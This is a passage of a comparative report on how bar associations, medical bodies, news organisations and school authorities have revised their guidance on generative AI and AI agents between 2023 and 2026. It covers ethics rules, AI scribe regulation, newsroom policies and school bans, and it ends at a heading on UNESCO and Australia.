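### New York writes 96 pages

The New York State Bar Association went from a task force report in 2024 to a full set of guidelines in 2026. Its House of Delegates approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. The pages still bear the label "Version 7" and a date about nine days before the vote, which suggests repeated redrafting.

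The association has organised them as numbered guidelines on particular duties. Two cover competence, one on using the tools and one on bias, reliability and "consequential uses". Two more cover verification, the second of which concerns AI that records, transcribes and summarises conversations. A text about chatbots could easily leave out these tools, because a lawyer may never type a prompt into a meeting recorder, even though it produces a written record of privileged conversations. There is also a guideline on agents and a recommendation for periodic updates.

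New York has kept a rule on fees that California reworded. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the state bar association told lawyers not to bill for time saved by AI or spent learning a new AI tool. California's 2026 text has no equivalent sentence about time spent learning AI tools.

### Two national bodies

The American Bar Association (ABA) cannot discipline lawyers, but state bars often follow its ethics opinions. In July 2024, its ethics committee expected to have to update Formal Opinion 512, but it does not seem to have done so. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, an opinion published by August 2026, still cites Opinion 512 for the ABA's position on lawyers' responsibility for AI-assisted work.

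Opinion 512 came out before Claude Code and ChatGPT agent went on sale, so it deals mainly with tools that answer prompts. States have since had to decide for themselves how to handle agents. Besides California and Florida, Oregon issued an opinion on agents that interview prospective clients, and Alabama covered agents in its general opinion.

The Bar Council of England and Wales revised its guidance after about 22 months, sooner than California did, and changed less. It mostly added products, cases and a study that were too recent for the January 2024 version to cover. California's committee addressed a new kind of system and named no products.

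### Is an agent an assistant?

Bar associations often compare AI to a junior employee when they explain how lawyers should supervise it. Most American states have a conduct rule, usually numbered 5.3, on supervising nonlawyers such as paralegals. Florida's 2024 opinion drew on that comparison, which works well enough for a draft that a lawyer reads before using.

Treating AI as an assistant works less well for an agent, and some bars have moved away from it. In a footnote to the 2026 guidance, California's committee explains that it uses "supervise" in its ordinary sense unless it refers specifically to the supervision rules. It bases a lawyer's duty to supervise "technological agents" on the duty of competence instead. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the lawyer supervises the company that provides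 the agent and the agent itself isn't treated as an assistant. Oregon's answer to whether firms can use such agents is "Yes, qualified".

The choice could affect what a lawyer has to show after something goes wrong. A lawyer who supervised a paralegal can point to training and instructions. Under California's approach, a lawyer would need to show they had understood how far the agent could act alone, what data it could reach and which safeguards would prevent errors. Some lawyers will need outside help with these more technical questions.

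### Old duties or new rules

These revisions reflect a disagreement about whether AI needs its own rules. The Alabama State Bar says AI "does not create new ethical duties for lawyers" and only puts existing ones, such as competence, confidentiality and candour, in a new setting. It applies these duties equally to solo practitioners and large firms, while accepting that their resources and risks differ. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that the guidance covers AI agents as well as generative tools.

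In a policy paper of August 2026, a committee of the New York City Bar Association, which is separate from the state association, called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports the proposal. The Model Rules are the ABA's template from which states draw their own rules. The committee's central principle is that AI may assist legal work but "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". Alabama would probably accept that principle, and differs from the committee mainly over where to write it down.

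Bars already use the old rules to discipline lawyers for misusing AI, which is the best evidence for Alabama's position. In April 2026, before California had changed any rule or replaced its guidance, its State Bar publicised three disciplinary matters that involved AI misuse and fabricated authorities. According to *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, on the law professors' blog Indisputably, the proposed comments spell out duties that most states' rules already imply.

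But some of the old duties are harder to apply than this suggests. Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to "reveal" client information, and it is unclear whether typing a client's secrets into a chatbot reveals them if no human ever reads them. California's committee needed a definition to settle this, and then changed the threshold of risk between its first and second drafts. The March draft on telling clients about AI also came close to creating a new duty, which may help explain why the committee softened it.

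The California Supreme Court's reason for wanting AI in the comments was more practical. It wanted lawyers across the state to know about the guidance. Lawyers have to know the conduct rules but can easily miss an advisory paper on a website. A national framework would also help lawyers who practise in several states and may now face Florida's list of forbidden tasks in one and California's supervision test in another.

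However, rules are slow to change. California's trustees approved new guidance less than nine months after the court's letter, but the comments are still in draft more than 15 months after it. The committee has already had to rewrite some of them once, which would be harder after the court had adopted them.

Florida left its advisory opinion in place while its Supreme Court changed the conduct rules on competence, confidentiality, candour and the supervision of nonlawyers, according to *AI in the Scales of Justice* (Baggé-Hernández, 2025). All four subjects are also on California's list. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* reports that Florida has since adopted a rule under which a lawyer who signs a pleading represents that they have verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI produced. Even with both changes, Florida still needs the opinion on agents that the governors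 are now considering.

Mohebbi and Brewer accept that California may eventually need to amend the rules themselves, not just the comments, but they would wait until AI raises problems that the existing rules do not adequately address. The New York City committee would not wait, but its plan depends on the ABA, and each state would then have to decide whether to adopt the result.

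## How have medical bodies changed their guidance for clinicians?

Some of the AI that doctors use legally counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates its sale in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does so in Britain. Medical bodies can therefore leave some questions to a device regulator, which journal editors and bar associations cannot do.

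Most medical bodies have revised their guidance on generative AI less often than the journals have, and about as often as the bar associations. NHS England, which oversees the National Health Service (NHS) in England, is the exception, with three versions in 15 months.

| Body | First text on generative AI in care | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Warning, May 2023; guidance, 18 January 2024 | Guidance apparently unchanged |
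| American Medical Association | Principles, November 2023 | Fuller policy in November 2024; more policies in June 2026; framework for agents in October 2026 |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Report, April 2024 | Apparently unchanged |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Guidance, 17 September 2025 | Playbooks and a certification added in 2026 |
| NHS England | Guidance on AI scribes, 27 April 2025 | Replaced in early 2026 and again on 29 July 2026 |

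### Two bodies with a single version

The World Health Organization (WHO) called for caution about language models in health care six months after ChatGPT's release. Its full guidance followed in January 2024 and covers large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data and produce other kinds. The guidance includes recommendations for governments, which have the main responsibility for setting standards (Baker McKenzie, 2024). The WHO appears to have issued only one edition, which its web page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* still lists.

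The WHO has been quicker to update the rules for its own staff. It released a second version in January 2026, which *Responsible AI @ WHO* (Pujari, 2026) linked to a rise in staff using public, unvetted AI tools for work. The difference may be because an employer can change its office rules without consulting governments.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the 70 American boards that license and discipline doctors. In April 2024, delegates from the boards adopted a report drafted by its ethics committee, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (FSMB, 2024). The report recommends best practices to the boards and lists clinical documentation among the tasks that AI could help with. In it, the federation favours a standard approach "anchored in ethical principles". This seems to be the only version of the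 report.

### The American Medical Association adds instead of replacing

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, adopted its first AI policy in 2018, well before ChatGPT. That policy is apparently still in force, since the AMA (2026) reprinted it alongside a resolution for that year's annual meeting. In November 2023, the AMA's board approved principles that covered generative AI. A longer policy followed a year later, and the AMA described it as "supplemental" to the earlier ones, so a doctor who wants the AMA's full position has to read several texts.

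The background in the longer policy has gone out of date faster than its recommendations. AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, dated November 2024, described the use of generative AI for clinical purposes as "relatively limited currently". By 2026 more than 80% of physicians reported using AI in their work, double the 2023 figure, according to AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*. That survey covers all kinds of AI and all professional uses, so the two are not directly comparable, but a reader who relied on the 2024 description would now be badly misled. The policy also discussed an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked two months later, and wrongly called ChatGPT "open-source". None of this affects what the policy asks for on oversight, disclosure, liability and privacy.

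The AMA's preferred term, "augmented intelligence", may cause more trouble. It emphasises that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, from October 2025, uses the term in the same way and makes the physician the "final decision-maker". The term suits software that advises a doctor, but for an agent that acts by itself, it describes the role the AMA wants AI to have rather than what the product does.

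AI autonomy had become a practical question by 2026, when Utah was piloting autonomous prescribing. The AMA's chief executive responded with a newspaper article about the pilot, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026). At the AMA's June 2026 meeting, delegates adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA also opposed letting autonomous or semi-autonomous systems replace a physician's review when insurers decide what to cover, and called for extra audits of insurers' tools after significant changes to a model. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes another new policy, which rules out licensing AI.

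The American Medical Association issued a governance framework for agentic AI in October (Gleeson, 2026), five months after California's bar addressed AI agents.

### Guidance that became a certification

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The coalition called it the first installment of their joint work (CHAI, 2025). The guidance is for organisations that provide care, and has seven elements according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025). Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen commented on it in JAMA in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

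In 2026 the coalition followed the guidance with governance playbooks, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that can demonstrate their governance, safeguards and monitoring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification gives hospitals an added reason to follow the guidance.

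### AI scribes: guidance meets a product that listens

An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, records a consultation and drafts the note. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a summary, often following a template. Some products also suggest clinical codes, write referral letters, fill in the patient's record or propose next steps.

Advice about typed chatbots does not fit AI scribes well. Doctors choose what to type into a chatbot, so they can follow a rule against entering personal details, like the one the Bar Council gives barristers. A scribe that followed this rule would be useless, because it has to record what the patient says. It may also record a relative or child in the room. Like a chatbot, it can make things up, but it can also mistranscribe the name of a drug or leave out a symptom.

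NHS England's guidance began in April 2025 and has changed quickly:

| Date | What NHS England or the MHRA did |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | NHS England publishes its first guidance on scribes |
| June 2025 | NHS England tells providers to stop using non-compliant products |
| 16 January 2026 | NHS England opens a register of 19 suppliers |
| January 2026 | NHS England revises the guidance to match the register |
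| 24 March 2026 | NHS England adds guidance on data protection and patients' information |
| 29 July 2026 | The MHRA decides which scribes are medical devices; NHS England publishes its third version |

NHS England wrote the first version of its guidance on ambient voice technology for the executives who run hospitals' technology and clinical information. They had to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the NHS's clinical safety documents and assess the risks to patients' data, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The guidance also gave them a long list of questions about what a product could do.

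In June, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote in a letter that several scribes still in widespread use did not meet the standards, Tech Monitor reported. Any scribe that summarised consultations now needed at least Class 1 medical device status, the lowest class, according to SSLMCs' summary for local doctors. NHS England also warned that liability for non-compliant products would fall on "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or individual clinicians", as quoted by Patient Safety Learning (2025).

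When NHS England (2026) announced the register, it estimated that scribes could save two or three minutes per consultation. The register was meant to make compliant products easier to find, but suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their applications are complete, and does not endorse any of them.

The second version of the guidance mostly brought the text into line with the register. It also limited pilots to four months, so that hospitals could not use open-ended trials to avoid the rules. NHS England dates the update to January 2026, but *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, dates it to March. January is more likely, because the second version describes further documents as due "in early 2026". The separate data protection guidance came out in March, which may have caused the confusion.

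That March guidance addressed whether clinicians need a patient's consent to use a scribe, a question that had not come up with typed chatbots. NHS England decided that explicit consent was not necessary for a patient's own care, but that being open with patients was essential, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Ahpra, Australia's health practitioner regulator, was stricter in its 2024 guidance on AI. It advised practitioners to get informed consent before recording a consultation, partly because recording without it could be a criminal offence.

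### The MHRA reverses a key assumption

The second version had a weak point that was outside NHS England's control. In NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a product that only transcribed speech was probably not a medical device, but one that used generative AI to summarise it "likely would qualify". In July 2026 the MHRA decided otherwise. What matters, according to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), is the purpose that the manufacturer gives the product in its instructions, labels and marketing, and not the technology inside it. The agency worked through nine examples, including these:

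| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Does exactly the same, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests codes for conditions mentioned aloud, for the clinician to review | No |
| Offers optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

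NHS England published the third version of its guidance the same day, along with a joint letter from its technology chief and the head of the MHRA. There was no response lag because the two bodies had coordinated. The second version had lasted about six months.

The Royal College of Physicians objected that this departed from earlier NHS guidance. It argued that scribes do more than record, because writing a summary involves selecting what is important enough to include. The college also feared that similar products would face different rules depending on how companies marketed them, and that clinicians and hospitals would bear more of the responsibility for errors.

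The MHRA's examples support the second point, because the first two products in the table work identically. In the agency's defence, a disclaimer does not exempt a company that makes medical claims elsewhere, and the agency expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of invented output through design before relying on warnings. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity.

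Patients may have lost less protection from the change than it seems. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so the Class 1 status that NHS England had required never involved an independent check. However, the device rules do require companies to monitor how Class 1 products perform after sale. A company whose scribe falls outside those rules no longer has that duty, although NHS England can still ask for monitoring through contracts.

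In all five of its examples of products that are not devices, the MHRA assumes that a clinician will review the output. NHS England makes the same assumption in the joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), which leaves users responsible for reviewing and approving anything a scribe produces before relying on it. The MHRA can therefore leave such products outside device regulation only if clinicians review the output effectively. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates complained that clinicians would have to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess. A month later, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England had found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses.

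A product's regulatory status can also change without any new guidance. If a software update adds suggested diagnoses to a simple AI scribe, the scribe becomes a medical device. NHS England therefore tells hospitals to review changes to what their products do and to secure contractual rights covering updates to the AI model.

### Why most medical bodies revised less often

General wording is the best-supported explanation for why some guidance has lasted longer. The AMA's 2018 policy has outlasted several generations of AI. The association has since defined five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians, including preserving trust through human connection and exercising clinical judgment, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*. A new model would not make either of those wrong. NHS England wrote about one type of product,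 a register and a legal classification, and had to revise its text when the register opened and again when the classification changed.

General wording can be less useful, though. A duty to exercise clinical judgment would give little help to a doctor deciding whether to let an AI scribe send a referral letter, whereas NHS England's guidance requires someone to approve the letter first. Some general texts may have lasted because they contain too little detail for events to contradict.

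Slower procedure explains some of the delay. In June 2024 the AMA's delegates could not agree on a report and two resolutions on AI, and put off the decision until November, according to MDedge. The editors of JAMA, which the AMA publishes, could change their rules for authors without a delegates' vote. But the AMA's board also approved the 2023 principles without waiting for the delegates. The FSMB's delegates meet every year, so they have had at least two chances to revise the report they adopted in 2024. Procedure can explain a delay of months, but not why a text has gone unchanged for more than two years.

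The third explanation, that device regulators supply the detail, does not fit generative AI in the United States well because, by the AMA's account, the FDA was not covering most of these tools. The FDA had authorised 882 AI devices by May 2024, most of them for radiology. In its November 2024 policy, the AMA wrote that ChatGPT and similar tools fell "well outside the definition of a regulated medical device", and that there was no regulatory structure for generative tools that support clinical decisions unless they met that definition. The AMA has since called on the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk.

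In England the device regulator, the MHRA, supplied some of the detail, but this led to an extra revision instead of preventing one. The MHRA's guidance does not cover how to use AI scribes safely when they are not medical devices, and refers readers back to NHS England for that.

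## How have news organisations changed their rules?

Journalists don't need a licence in most countries, so no board can bar them from the profession for misusing AI, and newsrooms write most of the rules themselves. Poynter, an American non-profit that trains journalists, argued in its first guide to writing an AI policy that an unlicensed profession can only set ethical standards "shop by shop". As a result, there are many separate policies, and an editor can change one without telling anyone outside the newsroom.

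### Ten European policies

In *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025) compared the AI policies of ten European news organisations. They chose outlets whose policies were online, some of them from the 52 organisations studied in *Policies in Parallel* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2023). They recorded a date and a link for the latest version of each policy, but two of the links lead to the wrong place.

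| News organisation | Date given | Where the link leads |
|---|---|---|
| ANP, Dutch news agency | April 2023 | A file on Google Drive |
| VG, Norway | April 2023 | A numbered entry among the paper's editorial decisions |
| Mediahuis, Belgium and the Netherlands | May 2023 | A file on an Irish newspaper's site, apparently dated 14 June 2023 |
| Le Parisien, France | May 2023 | A trade-press article about its parent group |
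| Financial Times, UK | May 2023 | The paper's own site |
| Ringier, Switzerland | May 2023 | A company announcement |
| The Guardian, UK | June 2023 | A post on its own site |
| Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany | December 2024 | ETH Zurich's page on AI in education |
| Der Spiegel, Germany | June 2023 | The Süddeutsche Zeitung's site |
| BBC, UK | February 2024 | A page of AI principles for suppliers |

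The ETH Zurich link also appears, with the same date, in the paper's list of university policies, so December 2024 is almost certainly the date of the university's policy. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's own policy is probably the one from June 2023, in which case there is no link for Der Spiegel.

With those corrections, eight of the policies date from April to June 2023. Kaffee and colleagues finished collecting documents no earlier than December 2024, so these eight had apparently lasted at least 18 months by then. That is longer than might be expected for rules written within a few months of ChatGPT's release, though the researchers could have missed a newer version posted elsewhere.

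Only the BBC is known to have revised its rules since. It is not known whether the other nine organisations have replaced, amended or kept theirs. For example, *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (2026) compares the Guardian's public documents up to 2025 with those of Reuters and the BBC, and links the differences in how they use AI partly to how each is funded, but it doesn't establish whether the Guardian's June 2023 text still applies.

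The European Union's AI Act has given news organisations at least one good reason to review their policies. In 2025 Kaffee and colleagues wrote that news organisations distributing AI-generated content had no current obligations under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, according to Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, publishers operating in the EU have had to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newsroom whose 2023 policy required an editor to check everything may therefore not have needed to change it.

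Rules on how staff use AI cannot address some newer concerns. Ole Reissmann, Der Spiegel's director of AI, told the Reuters Institute that the magazine now breaks up its journalism and gives the pieces to an AI system it does not control, which reassembles them under the magazine's name. Der Spiegel is therefore working with companies such as Google on how their products present its work.

### The Associated Press turns a ban into a list of uses

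The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, issued its first standards on generative AI in August 2023. A month earlier, it had signed a deal that let OpenAI train on its archive, according to Popular Science's *Associated Press sets its first AI rules for journalists*. The main rule was that staff could not use AI to produce text or images for publication (Fortune, 2023). Barrett wrote in AP's announcement, *Standards around generative AI*, that the central role of its journalists, "gathering, evaluating and ordering facts into news stories", would not change.

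AP's next update made three exceptions to its ban on AI-generated text. According to *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, a copy of the announcement published by the trade association America's Newspapers, AP would "allow for some experimentation" with Spanish translations, summaries and headlines. Every item had to start from an AP journalist's work, and an AP journalist had to edit it before publication. AP was particularly careful about translation, which it said could change a story considerably, and had its Spanish-language staff edit the results.

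AP also changed its description of the journalist's role. The update describes it as "gathering, evaluating and editing news stories", dropping the earlier phrase "ordering facts into news stories". The new wording may only be tidier, but the dropped phrase is a fair description of writing, and AP had just allowed software to write some of the words that its journalists would then edit.

By July 2026 the AP had included the exceptions in a general list of permitted uses. Journalists may use AI for early-stage research, translation, transcription, document summaries, grammar, search optimisation, headlines and story summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review all output. The MediaPost article relays another outlet's report and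 does not mention images, so it is unclear whether the 2023 rule on images still applies.

AP has kept a human responsible for what it publishes, but it now lets that person delegate far more to AI. Allowing AI for research is probably the biggest step. An editor can check a short headline against its story, but a journalist who asks a chatbot for background may have no easy way to notice what it left out.

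AP's experiments also went beyond the three uses in its earlier update. *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*, based on an interview with an AP product manager, describes an assistant that could also produce "write-throughs", or updated versions of developing stories. AP had built the assistant outside its publishing system, so it did not necessarily break the rules.

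The AP Stylebook, which many other newsrooms follow, is a separate text and mostly covers how to write about AI. The May 2026 edition has a new entry on AI agents, which advises writers who use the term to explain what the technology is doing in each case (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). The new entry could count as a change to AP's rules on AI or just to its vocabulary.

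### The BBC keeps several texts

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, set out three principles for generative AI in October 2023. It would act in the public's best interests, put talent and creativity first, and be open about its use of the technology. These principles are general enough to apply to almost any tool. The BBC later issued more detailed guidance, which it revised after several months of pilots, according to IBC, the news site of an annual trade show for broadcasters. One pilot used AI to subtitle radio programmes on BBC Sounds. Rhodri Talfan Davies, the executive in charge, called the subtitles' accuracy "impressive" and extended the trial.

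The BBC was much more restrictive about journalism. Its editorial guidance for staff ruled out generative AI for factual research and news stories, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. If that ban still stands in December 2026, a BBC researcher cannot use AI for a task that AP now expressly allows. The BBC may have relaxed its ban, as AP did.

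The BBC's Editorial Guidelines sit above all this and cover everything it makes. A new edition replaced the 2019 one on 1 September 2025 and includes more guidance on how programme-makers should use AI. AI was hardly the main point, though, and Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* focused mostly on the BBC moving impartiality above accuracy in its list of priorities.

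How long the BBC went between revisions depends on the document. The Editorial Guidelines lasted six years, through all of the early ChatGPT period, while the AI guidance changed much sooner. Kaffee and colleagues list a third document, the page of principles for suppliers. A producer inside the BBC would also have had to follow the staff guidance.

The BBC has also changed who applies the rules. By 2026 it had a responsible AI team, led by James Fletcher, that handles risk and evaluates AI systems. The Editorial Policy unit is still responsible for the editorial principles. Fletcher told the Reuters Institute that BBC staff already make most editorial decisions themselves and go to a central team when they need support. He said he wants to extend this model to AI.

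### Codes for the whole industry

Poynter published a model AI policy in March 2024, with blanks for each newsroom to fill in. It refined the text after a conference that June and issued a larger update in June 2025 (Poynter, 2025). Newsrooms had asked what their photo and graphics teams could do and what the people building chatbots owed their readers, so the update included sections on visual journalism and news products. Most newsrooms that Poynter's Kelly McBride talked to were avoiding AI when the first version came out, but a year later many were trying small experiments.

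The 2025 update came with a short policy that newsrooms could show to readers. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) makes journalists responsible for everything they publish, but allows for chatbot answers that reach readers "without prior human review". Newsrooms that publish such answers promise safeguards, verified training material and regular monitoring by editors. This departs from the rule that a journalist checks everything first, but it is hard to see how else a newsroom could run a chatbot. Readers expect an answer within seconds, so editors can only check the system and a sample of its answers.

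The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, has moved much more slowly. In 2026 it drafted the first revision of its code of ethics in 12 years and the sixth in about a century. Noveck (2026) reported in September, in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, that AI was the first reason for the update, which takes about a year of meetings and feedback. The 967-word draft is 73 words longer than the existing code, which is voluntary and unenforced.

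Britain's press regulator, IPSO, has relied on its existing code. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the Editors' Code applies to all published content, whatever tools the journalists used. The code's first clause requires care not to publish inaccurate information, so a newspaper that prints an invented quotation could breach it whether a reporter or a chatbot made the quotation up.

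### Changes that nobody announces

Newsrooms write their AI policies for their own staff, so staff need to know when a policy changes, but readers generally don't. Newsrooms also have no court or trustees to satisfy, and often have no fixed place to publish a policy. The State Bar of California, by contrast, published a marked-up copy of its new guidance.

Some newsrooms promise to keep their policies current. The Narwhal, a Canadian magazine, has a working group that "will regularly evaluate and update" its standards, according to OpenNews. Such a promise does not oblige a newsroom to list the changes it makes.

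How a newsroom publishes its policy also affects whether readers can tell that it has changed. VG numbers its entries, which should make it fairly easy to see when the paper adds a new decision. ANP's policy is in a Google Drive file, which the owner can replace without changing the link. Poynter advises newsrooms to post a short public summary linked to a full policy, but an editor could update one and forget the other.

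Many policies are never made public. In one group of newsrooms surveyed by the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, four had published a policy, three had an internal one and six were drafting theirs. A count of public documents would have missed the three internal policies. The Reuters Institute also found some newsrooms whose journalists were using tools like ChatGPT without any formal rules.

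CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a journalism think tank's review of the research, warns that newsrooms may have updated their internal policies since the studies it covers came out. Becker and colleagues have replaced their September 2023 paper with an updated version.

AP's guidelines show how much the public record could overstate the time each version lasts. AP issued its first standards in August 2023 and the list described by MediaPost in July 2026, 35 months later. With one known update in between, each version seems to have lasted about a year and a half on average. But AP reviews its AI guidelines monthly and updates them every six months, according to the interview with its product manager. If AP had kept to that cycle from the start, it would have made about five updates, and the public record would make each version seem to last almost three times as long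 as it did. Some of those updates were presumably too small to count as new versions. AP's vice president for standards had originally thought that updates might come as often as every three months.

*AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (White, 2026), a news roundup of 19 October, listed an AP announcement about its updated standards. The announcement could refer to a new revision or to the one in July. If it refers to July's, counting it as a separate revision would make AP's rules look more short-lived than they are.

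Old versions of guidance also stay in circulation. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines* directed editors to AP's August 2023 post as a model, although AP had since relaxed a ban it contained. In the same article, the head of product at Reuters said that publishers "need to keep reviewing our policies".

The safest approach is to count each of the eight European policies from 2023 as having lasted until December 2024, when Kaffee and colleagues were still collecting data, and to treat it as censored after that, meaning its later status is unknown. Counting the policies as still in force in December 2026 would assume they lasted two more years, which nobody has observed.

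## How have schools, universities and exam bodies changed their rules?

Many education bodies first banned generative AI or warned about it, then allowed it under conditions. Some are now changing their assessments. Teachers set essays to make students think, so requiring students to verify AI output doesn't help, because even a flawless chatbot essay doesn't show what the student has learned. Lawyers mostly don't have this problem, because a court can rely on an accurate brief whoever drafted it.

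### New York City blocks, unblocks and restricts again

New York City runs the largest school district in the United States, and other districts have tended to watch what it does.

| Date | What the district did |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, which officials confirmed in early January 2023 |
| 18 May 2023 | Reversed its position |
| 4 October 2023 | Announced an AI Policy Lab |
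| 24 March 2026 | Published its first citywide guidance, as a preliminary version |
| 2 September 2026 | Began a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI up to eighth grade |

GovTech reported that the department acted in December because schools had asked it to. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, its spokesperson cited harm to learning and doubts about the tool's safety and accuracy. The department put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites that also included YouTube and Netflix, but schools could ask for access and students could still use it at home. Still, Klein (2023), in *180 Degree Turn*, credits the decision with spurring other districts to follow.

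The schools chancellor, David Banks, ended the policy after about five months. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students who would work with it as adults. He did not argue that ChatGPT had become safer or more accurate. He also mentioned talks with technology companies and with teachers already using AI in class.

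The district then took almost three years to write citywide guidance. New York City Public Schools (2026) sorted uses into a "traffic light" scheme. Staff could use AI to brainstorm lesson plans (green), but a trained professional had to review AI translations before students saw them (yellow). No one could use AI for grading or counselling (red). Chalkbeat noted that the department had not yet decided whether students could use AI for homework. Officials planned a final version for June.

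In September, under a new mayor, the district banned the tools for younger students, which settled much of that question. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). In high schools, up to 50,000 students can take part in five supervised pilots, one of which limits students to 15 minutes a week. There are exceptions for students with disabilities, English learners and career courses.

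Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, calls this "yet another about-face". That is fair for students, but the rules for staff hardly changed. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI but not grade with it. The new ban is much broader than the old one. The district blocked one website in 2022, and it now plans to switch off the generative features in roughly 38 other education products and drop any product whose features it cannot switch off. Blocking websites could not have covered AI inside software that schools already use.

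Los Angeles, which had also blocked ChatGPT early on (Education Week, 2023), announced a moratorium for students of all ages on the same day as New York. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education non-profit Digital Promise, told Klein that New York's decision felt like a "knee-jerk reaction", almost the words Banks had used about the first ban. He objected that wealthier children will learn to use AI at home and poorer ones will not. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group, complained that the city had not gone far enough and would make high-school students "guinea pigs".

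New York City Public Schools' policy covers only the 2026–27 school year, so the district will have to decide again within a year, whether or not the technology changes. A group of students, parents, teachers and experts will recommend in April 2027 what should follow, according to the district's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

### England keeps its policy paper and adds to it

England's Department for Education set out its position on 29 March 2023 and has never banned AI in schools. In its first statement, as reported by Booth in *ChatGPT*, the department said that schools and colleges "may wish to review" their homework policies. The second edition of its *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), published seven months later, kept this advice and added sections on data privacy and intellectual property.

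The department's update history lists three more changes, in January, June and August 2025. The June update only added a link to training materials, and the August one added a summary of guidance and research by the schools inspectorate, Ofsted. If only substantive revisions count, the first version lasted seven months and the second lasted 15. Counting all five versions, which appeared in less than 29 months, the average gap between revisions was about seven months.

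Some of the wording went out of date before the department revised it. The October 2023 edition named Google Bard as an example of a chatbot. Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024, but the department's summary page kept the old name until January 2025, when the department replaced it with Microsoft Copilot.

The department has since put most of its new detail into separate documents. In January 2025 it published product safety expectations for companies that sell AI to schools. The updated version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), became "standards" in January 2026 and gained new sections, including one on pupils' cognitive development. The department also updated its training materials in May 2026. The policy paper itself had not changed since August 2025, according to *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*, a guide by the tutoring company Third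 Space Learning.

This arrangement keeps the main text stable, but it has not satisfied schools. In September 2026 a committee of MPs heard that school leaders were struggling to keep up (Tes, *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance*, 2026). A fortnight later its chair said that schools "urgently need" a framework (Tes, *Helen Hayes*, 2026). By then the department had hired a consultancy to write national standards for teachers' use of AI (Tes, *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks*, 2026).

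### UNESCO and Australia write for other authorities

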